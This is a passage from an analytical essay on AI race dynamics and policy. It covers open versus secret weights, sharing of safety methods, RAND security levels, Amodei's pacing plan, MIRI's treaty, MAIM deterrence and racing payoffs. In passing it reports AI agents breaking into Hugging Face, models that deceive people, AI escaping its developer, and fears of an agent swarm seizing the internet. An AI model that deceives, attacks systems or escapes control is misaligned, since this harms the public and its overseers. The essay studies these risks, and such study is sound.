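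In the autumn, the US government took some narrower steps against China. An order made public in October banned DeepSeek from federal civilian systems. In November, the government tightened its rules on remote access to American chips. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) describes this as an attempt to stop China from training its best models on those chips. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that the government was also considering that month whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models.

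On 20 November, the Republican chairmen of two House committees called for a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and high-risk critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. But Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that they also recommended a national programme to develop American open-weight models, which would have "lawful access" to frontier models for training.

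None of these measures can retrieve a model that people have already downloaded. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that the United States should make safer open models a national priority because it will otherwise leave the field to China. This could improve safety for the many users who just want a good, cheap model. It would do less about the careless user in Alexander's argument, who can choose a different model or try to remove the safeguards from a safer one.

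### What secrecy costs

A developer that keeps its work secret preserves its lead but also hides danger from people who might respond to it. When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it could say only that the intruder was AI agent software of unknown origin. OpenAI publicly confirmed the following week that the agents were its own. Bostrom argues that openness about capabilities lets a government see when and where it needs to intervene, and gives everyone else more time to prepare.

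Amodei thinks the most dangerous model may be one that a government trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. A rule about open release wouldn't affect such a model, because nobody would plan to release it. Governments can also be secretive about their precautions. The Straits Times reports that the White House may never publish its testing framework. If it doesn't, outsiders won't be able to judge whether the tests are strict enough.

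Secrecy also makes agreements harder to check. Suppose two companies agree to stop training new models for six months. If each can train a model without the other noticing, neither can tell whether the other has kept its promise or is training a model it hasn't released. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, this kind of hidden progress makes racing more tempting. Developers of open-weight models can also train in secret, but each release at least shows everyone how far they have got.

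Secrecy can keep safety methods from other teams, which is its most relevant drawback for containment. A leader may have spent years learning how to contain its AI, while a follower about to build a similar system knows none of those methods. The leader has a selfish reason to help, because improving containment at the most careless team does far more to keep every AI contained than improving it further at the careful ones.

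### Sharing safety methods without sharing capability

Bostrom calls openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good" as long as it does not reveal too much else. He expects safety researchers to share most of their work anyway, so a general move towards openness would speed up capability research more than safety research. This is a reason for developers to publish selectively.

Some safety methods reveal almost nothing about how to build a powerful AI. Hugging Face has shared a way of storing models that prevents a downloaded file from secretly running malicious code, according to The Indian Express' *What is Open Secure AI Alliance?*. A developer can use it without learning how anyone else trained a model. HPE is contributing tools closer to containment, which check an AI system's identity before it can reach sensitive resources.

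Other methods improve the model itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, published an influential version in 2017 as a way to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. OpenAI then used the method to train ChatGPT. Developers also use it to teach models to refuse dangerous requests, so it is a safety method that also gave everyone who adopted it a better product.

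Microsoft's contribution to the alliance falls somewhere in between. It is a tool that uses several AI agents to look for exploitable software flaws. Defenders can use its findings to repair a program, but attackers could also use them to break in.

Containment is relatively easy to share because it consists mostly of equipment and rules around the model rather than changes to how the model learns. Developers may eventually be able to separate safety from capability inside a model too. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on modular training as a possible way to make open weights safer, presumably by letting developers leave out dangerous abilities before release.

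### Where the two sides part

The two sides disagree about how much harm one careless user could do. If *n* people can run a model, and each independently has a probability *q* of causing a catastrophe with it, the chance that at least one of them does so is:

*1 − (1 − q)ⁿ*

If *q* is the chance that any one user causes a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of 10,000 users does so is about 1% when *q* is one in a million and 63% when it is one in 10,000. These numbers are invented, but they show why people can agree that almost all users are harmless and still disagree about open release. People have used open-weight models for years without a catastrophe, which suggests that *q* has been very low, but this is much weaker evidence about far more capable models.

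The letter's signatories and Amodei also disagree about whether defenders gain as much as attackers. The signatories think that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Amodei replies that this may be wrong for biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials. Defending against such a weapon would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders are probably more evenly matched, since a company can often repair a software flaw within days or weeks of finding it.

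If the answer differs between fields, testing each model before release makes more sense than a general rule for or against openness. But tests of open models have to account for how users may change the weights afterwards, and they are useful only if somebody can block the release of a model that fails.

The value of secrecy also depends on how long it lasts. Open-weight models have recently been about four to seven months behind closed models in hacking skills, so a closed developer may be protecting a lead of only a few months. Supporters of openness can reasonably argue that such a short lead does not justify hiding so much from the public. However, a few months might be enough for Bostrom's six-month safety project, or for software companies to repair many flaws before attackers get an equally capable model, though it would be far too short for a vaccine programme.

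Alexander notes that the United States failed to keep its nuclear designs from the Soviet Union, and that the world has survived so far. He still thinks that sending the plans for an unstable bomb to every library in the country would have been a disaster. The comparison may even overstate how well secrecy would work for AI, because someone who steals a bomb design still has to find uranium or plutonium, while someone who steals a model's weights needs only suitable hardware.

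## Ways to keep a careful team from being overtaken

A leading team that has contained a dangerous AI needs time, *T*, to make other teams' systems safe or harmless, and it must finish before its lead, *L*, runs out. It can try to shorten *T* by using the contained AI to help. It can protect *L* by preventing leaks, or lengthen it by persuading everyone to slow down or by holding a rival back. Some people think it should instead go faster to build a bigger lead.

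### Using the lead

In *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin and Denkenberger consider how a local solution such as containment could help make every AI on Earth safe. An international agreement could spread the use of containment, or the contained AI could help its owners deal with everyone else's AIs.

#### Safety research and defences

A contained AI that can do research might let the leader finish its plan much sooner. Suppose the plan would take people 18 months and the lead is six. If the AI can do a share *f* of the work and does it *a* times as fast, the plan takes:

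*18 × (1 − f + f/a) months*

An AI that does half of the work ten times as fast would cut the total time from 18 months to about 10. Even if the AI did its half instantly, the other half would still take nine months. For the team to finish within six months, the AI would have to take over more than two-thirds of the work.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that AI could greatly speed up the work of protecting people. Much of that work is political, such as passing laws or reaching an agreement with a rival government, and these processes are slow, especially in democracies. AI might help people deliberate, but it can't make a parliament or a rival state decide ten times as fast. It would speed up a plan far more if the plan consisted mostly of technical work, such as repairing software.

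The leader also has to trust work done by the system it is trying to contain. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues call this an irresponsible gamble. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. They argue that an early system may be too weak to solve the hardest safety problems, while a stronger one is more dangerous to use. Either the AI has to want to help or its keepers have to get useful work out of an AI that doesn't, and Scher and colleagues think both are unlikely.

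They may be too pessimistic about the second possibility, at least for work that people can check. A team can test a software repair before installing it, but a new method of giving a superintelligence safe goals is much harder to test, because a mistake might become visible only once the system is too powerful to correct.

The idea is still mostly a research programme. OpenAI set up a team to build an automated safety researcher but disbanded the team in 2024. Anthropic has a team that works on automating safety research. When Scher and colleagues wrote, no company had published a detailed plan for doing it.

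The leader could also use its AI to build defences for everyone. Amodei thinks well-directed AI systems are likely to be among the best tools against AI that others build carelessly. The main objection is that attackers may move first. Defenders might eventually secure all critical software, but Scher and colleagues expect a period when AI can already attack critical software that defenders have not yet secured.

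#### Stopping everyone else

The leader might use its AI to gain enough power to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one. The LessWrong commenter attributed this plan to researchers working on Oracle AI. According to Turchin and Denkenberger, it might be enough for the AI to excel at designing weapons or at political strategy, even if it did not improve itself and was not superintelligent. The AI could then serve as an "AI Nanny", a system that watches for dangerous AI projects and stops them. If this worked, the leader would need to stay ahead only once, because there would be no more followers.

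People who fear concentrated power find this the most alarming option. To stop every dangerous project, the leader would have to monitor every government and company with enough computing power, and be able to overrule any of them. If it misused that position, elections, courts and rival states could restrain it only as long as it let them. Scher and colleagues estimate that, on the present path, perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly could protect people from a dictator abroad but could also empower one at home.

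The plan can do harm even if nobody carries it out. Turchin and Denkenberger warn that it gives developers a motive to militarise AI. A rival that expects to lose its independence also has a reason to attack before the leader is ready.

Using a lead in AI to dominate rivals may not work either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI advancing through numbered levels of capability. A country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29. Leads have recently lasted only months, which is much closer to the second case. The leader would also need time to manufacture any weapons its AI designed. An intelligence explosion could widen the gap, but it would also make the leader's AI harder to control, and without control the leader has no advantage.

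No leading company publicly proposes to take over the world to make it safe. Amodei denies that Anthropic's strategy is to rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he also writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first, so he thinks it matters who is ahead.

### Preventing leaks

Better security can keep leaks from shortening the lead, *L*. In the earlier example, a leak of methods cut a 12-month lead to three months. But security can't make *L* longer than the time followers need to catch up through their own work.

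The usual starting point is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND. It ranks a company's security by the attackers the company could probably stop:

| Security level | Attackers the company can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal hacking groups and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states |
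| 5 | Those states' top-priority operations |

A team with a really dangerous AI would want level 5 security, since stealing that AI would presumably be a top priority for several governments. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote that people generally placed AI companies at levels 2 to 3, and that no quick fix could take a company to level 4 or 5 within a few months. A leader that plans to tighten security once its AI becomes dangerous might therefore lose its lead before the work is finished.

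Security had improved little by December 2026, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 3 or slightly below. Both companies say they are investing in security.

Outsiders have checked very little of this. The break-ins by the startups Hacktron and Cathedral were in effect independent tests, and both of the companies they broke into did badly for firms that want to keep out foreign intelligence services. But neither startup is known to have reached any weights, so the break-ins are better evidence of how well the companies protect their messages and code than of how well they protect their best-guarded machines. Evaluators who work inside the companies could fill part of this gap, though it is much easier to check that staff follow the rules than to find out whether a state could get past them.

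The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also wants stronger protection against model theft, measures against unauthorised distillation, and restrictions on China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Only the first two concern leaks. Chip restrictions would slow followers even without a theft, and would limit what they could do with anything they stole.

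In the long run, how well these measures work may depend on AI. It can help a company find and repair flaws in its systems, but it can also help thieves find those flaws. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it is still unknown whether companies or thieves will gain more.

### Slowing everyone down

If a follower is *G* points behind on some measure of capability and advances *v* points a year, the lead in years is:

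*L = G/v*

If both sides halve their pace, the recent gap of 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index stays the same, but the lead doubles from about seven months to 14. Safety research can continue at full speed, so *T* need not change. If only the leader halves its pace, the follower still reaches the leader's present level in about seven months and overtakes the leader after about 14.

Scher and colleagues make a similar estimate for countries. They think that if the United States stopped on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped and no other country did, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

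#### Amodei's plan

In September 2026, Amodei, the head of one of the leading AI companies, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He called for a slowdown because AI had begun to speed up AI research and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The title echoes a July open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*.

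He wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, rather than to stop training. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access as its employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Some of this would need help from governments, because companies face legal obstacles to coordinating.
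3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can check what the other is doing.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now study these dangers. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. That is about as long as the 18-month and two-year safety plans discussed earlier, and far longer than recent leads.

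The first step, admitting evaluators, has made the most progress. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit them, and by the end of November Amodei had reported that evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. Evaluators make it possible to check a promise to slow down, but they don't slow anything down by themselves, and the companies have not yet made each other such a promise.

It is also unclear what such a promise would cover. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who endorsed the call, thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. Holding them back would make distillation harder and might prevent some misuse, but it would not reduce the risk that an AI escapes from the company that built it. Each company would also know even less about its rivals'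 progress.

#### What governments have done

In late September, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). It is voluntary and, as Gan points out, sets no limit on speed.

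Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump has refused to slow down, on the grounds that whoever wins at AI wins overall. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times accused Amodei of trying to hold China back and exclude it from decisions about AI. The accusation is easy to understand, because Amodei is asking China to cooperate on safety while asking his own government to keep China behind through chip restrictions.

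Axios reported in September that the two governments had agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to begin a dialogue on superintelligence, with another exchange due by November. Amodei welcomed the channel in his November essay. The channel might prevent an accident from turning into a military crisis, but it doesn't oblige either country to slow down.

In the same essay he outlined a possible American law. It would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and give evaluators access. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from taking over AI research completely, and pace progress at the frontier more generally. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new AI for research is a small voluntary version of such a limit. If the law applied to every company in the United States, none would lose ground to an American rival by obeying it, but Chinese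 companies could still catch up.

#### A treaty with inspections

MIRI's draft treaty would go much further and halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition that included as many countries as possible. Its rules depend on how much computing a training run uses, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations):

| Training run | Rule |
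|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No restriction |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |

The treaty would set a low limit on the computing used to train a model, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used to train R1. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty would make exceptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

Scher and colleagues think countries could verify these limits because advanced AI needs thousands of expensive chips that come from very few factories. Governments would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections, informants and intelligence services, and would track new ones from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would need constant physical access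 to the monitored chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant monitoring devices.

The limit on chips leaves some room for cheating. If each H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly half its maximum, a secret group of 16 chips would reach the lower threshold in about a week and the upper one in about two years. A cheat could go faster by combining several hidden groups, but would be more likely to be discovered.

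Better methods would gradually make the limits useless. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that computing needs fall threefold a year. At that rate, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Inspectors would soon have to monitor home computers. The treaty would therefore also ban some AI research. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do that research, so governments could interview them and encourage whistleblowers.

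This part of the treaty seems hardest to enforce. In the forum discussion *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, James Miller quotes a scene from his book *Singularity Rising* in which an American president considers letting China monitor his AI programme. He gives up the idea because each country would build a fake programme for the other to watch and continue the real one in secret. Miller's fictional programme consists of 20 software engineers. A modern one needs a data centre, which is much harder to hide, but a small group looking for better methods might still escape notice.

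Scher and colleagues admit that inspections could cause leaks and that the treaty would give up America's lead. They also admit that it would create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, though they expect continued development would create more. Since the treaty leaves existing chips in place, a country that openly withdrew might build a superintelligence quickly. Other members would respond with diplomacy and sanctions, then disrupt the project if necessary.

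The political will for such a treaty does not exist, so MIRI also suggests starting with smaller steps that build confidence. Turchin and Denkenberger thought only a spectacular accident could win support for an international agency strong enough to shut down AI laboratories. The attack on Hugging Face has led to evaluators, a voluntary accord and an incident channel, but not to such an agency.

### Deterring or sabotaging a rival

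A country that can't persuade a rival to slow down could try to force it to. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that major powers should rely on the threat of sabotage, an arrangement they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Any state that tried to build a superintelligence could expect its rivals to wreck the project, first by covert sabotage, then by open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing its data centres. If every state believes the threat, none starts such a project, so no attack is needed.

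Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take the proposal seriously because it might slow the most advanced projects on both sides while researchers work on safety. Turchin and Denkenberger mention a precedent, the Stuxnet computer virus, which destroyed centrifuges Iran was using to enrich uranium.

Progress in AI is hard to observe, unlike Iran's centrifuges, which were physical machines in a known place. Rivals can't tell from a satellite picture whether a data centre is training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions. Rendall and colleagues add that even direct tests of an AI's abilities are imprecise and often wrong. A state might therefore attack a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one. Containment makes these mistakes more likely, because a careful team that isolates its AI also hides it from the people deciding whether to attack.

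Sabotage can destroy a data centre, but it also leaves intact the methods its owner has discovered, which drive much of AI progress. If better methods cut computing needs threefold a year, a training run that now takes 100,000 chips would take about 11,000 after two years and 1,200 after four. An attacker would have to find and destroy smaller and smaller targets. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that deterrence could delay progress but not stop it permanently.

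Better security would also make deterrence more dangerous. A leader that reaches RAND's security level 5 is well protected against theft, but rivals will struggle to sabotage it quietly. That would leave them only the threat of a missile strike, which could start a nuclear war.

Governments might not carry out the threat. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over what looks like harmless research, especially while many officials still regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think this could change if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. By then, though, an attack might be too late. No government appears to have adopted MAIM as official policy, and an unannounced threat is unlikely to deter anyone.

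### The case for and against racing

The main safety argument for racing is that a longer lead makes any plan for using it easier to carry out. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely because a healthy lead would let it use part of that lead for extra safety work and negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Turchin and Denkenberger had earlier called this extra time a "safety time gap". They thought Google might be one to two years ahead of its competitors at the time, which could have been enough for an 18-month plan.

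They also thought the first team might be the most careful. The Manhattan Project brought together some of the world's best scientists, who studied whether a nuclear explosion could set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. Later bomb projects took greater risks. The Soviet Union exploded a bomb over its own troops, and Indian scientists dropped explosives meant for their first bomb while assembling it. If AI follows the same pattern, a clear win by the first project would be safer than a close finish.

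#### Whether the leader would spend its lead

A lead improves safety only if the leader is willing to give up some of it. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner took this for granted. In their view, the Trump administration has pursued global dominance in AI but shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would share human goals. They quote a warning from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival. Such officials would keep racing however large their lead.

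Companies may be more willing to give up some of their lead, as Anthropic did when it delayed its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei hopes to lead a "Race to the Top", in which competitors copy the safety practices of a successful company, but he admits that Anthropic being ahead has accelerated the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that Anthropic is encouraging others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. Better safety practices don't make up for a faster race if even the best ones are inadequate. Amodei says a company can also set an example from second place, though less effectively.

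Racing also reduces the time for safety research. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's example, a race doubles the speed of progress, so researchers can study and use each generation of AI for only half as long before a more dangerous one replaces it. A leader may lose more preparation time than the few months it gains on its rival.

#### What the rival does in response

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a payoff table to describe two countries' choice of whether to race. The first number in each cell is the value to a country that accepts the usual case for racing. The second adjusts that value for the dangers of a race and the difficulty of turning a lead into lasting dominance.

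| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3, still 3 | 0, still 0 |
| Country races | 4, reduced to 3 | 2, reduced to 1 |

With the first set of numbers, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does, but with the second, it gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back. The paper concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is true of strict dominance, but racing still never does worse than holding back, and it does better if the rival races, so a country that could not influence its rival would still have a reason to race.

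Their case depends on the claim that a country can influence its rival. Suppose the rival races with probability *q* if the country races, and with probability *r* if it holds back. With the revised payoffs, racing is worth 3 − 2*q* and holding back is worth 3 − 3*r*, so holding back is better if:

*r < 2q/3*

Restraint is the better choice only if it cuts the rival's chance of racing by more than a third. If the rival is 90% likely to race when the other side does, restraint must lower that chance below 60%. With the original payoffs, it would have to fall below about 27%. These thresholds are illustrations, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend their numbers to show only the order of the outcomes. They also note that extinction might be much worse than a rival's victory, which would strengthen the case for restraint.

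The rival's response also determines what happens to the lead. Suppose again that the leader is 8 points ahead and both sides advance 14 points a year. The leader then increases its pace by half for a year:

| Follower's pace | Gap after a year | Lead at the follower's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 14 points a year | 15 points | About 13 months |
| Rises to 18.5 points a year | 10.5 points | About 7 months |
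| Rises to 21 points a year | 8 points | Less than 5 months |

If the follower does not react, the leader nearly doubles its lead by racing. If the follower speeds up by about a third, the leader gains no time. If the follower matches the leader's acceleration, the leader ends up with less time than before, even though the gap in capability is the same. Both sides also reach dangerous capabilities sooner.

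The key question is whether a follower could and would speed up in response. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think racing could be a self-fulfilling prophecy, because a rival that sees a country race for dominance will conclude that it must race too. In 2025 they saw little sign that governments were already racing, since states were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many companies published their models' weights.

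Rendall and colleagues still held this view in October 2026. They argue that China does not publicly talk or act as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first, and quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks that people associated with the United States created and spread almost all of the story that it is. The two papers are not independent, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum helped write both. Public behaviour is also weak evidence about secret projects, because a government that wanted to win by surprise would have good reason to look uninterested.

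The argument about provocation applies better to governments than to companies. Leading American companies already compete closely, so one more company trying to go faster would change little. Chinese companies may be going about as fast as their chips allow. In that case, American racing could speed them up only if it led the Chinese government to give them much more money and hardware, or to steal more from the leader. A frightened government might well do both. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that a state about to fall permanently behind would consider theft, sabotage and even military strikes.

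The United States could also lengthen its lead by holding China back instead of going faster itself. Amodei wants to use chip restrictions and better security to do this while American companies slow down. If it worked, safety researchers would gain time and the United States would keep its lead. But Chinese officials might see little difference between a rival that speeds up and one that holds China back, and the reaction in the Global Times suggests that at least some would see it that way.
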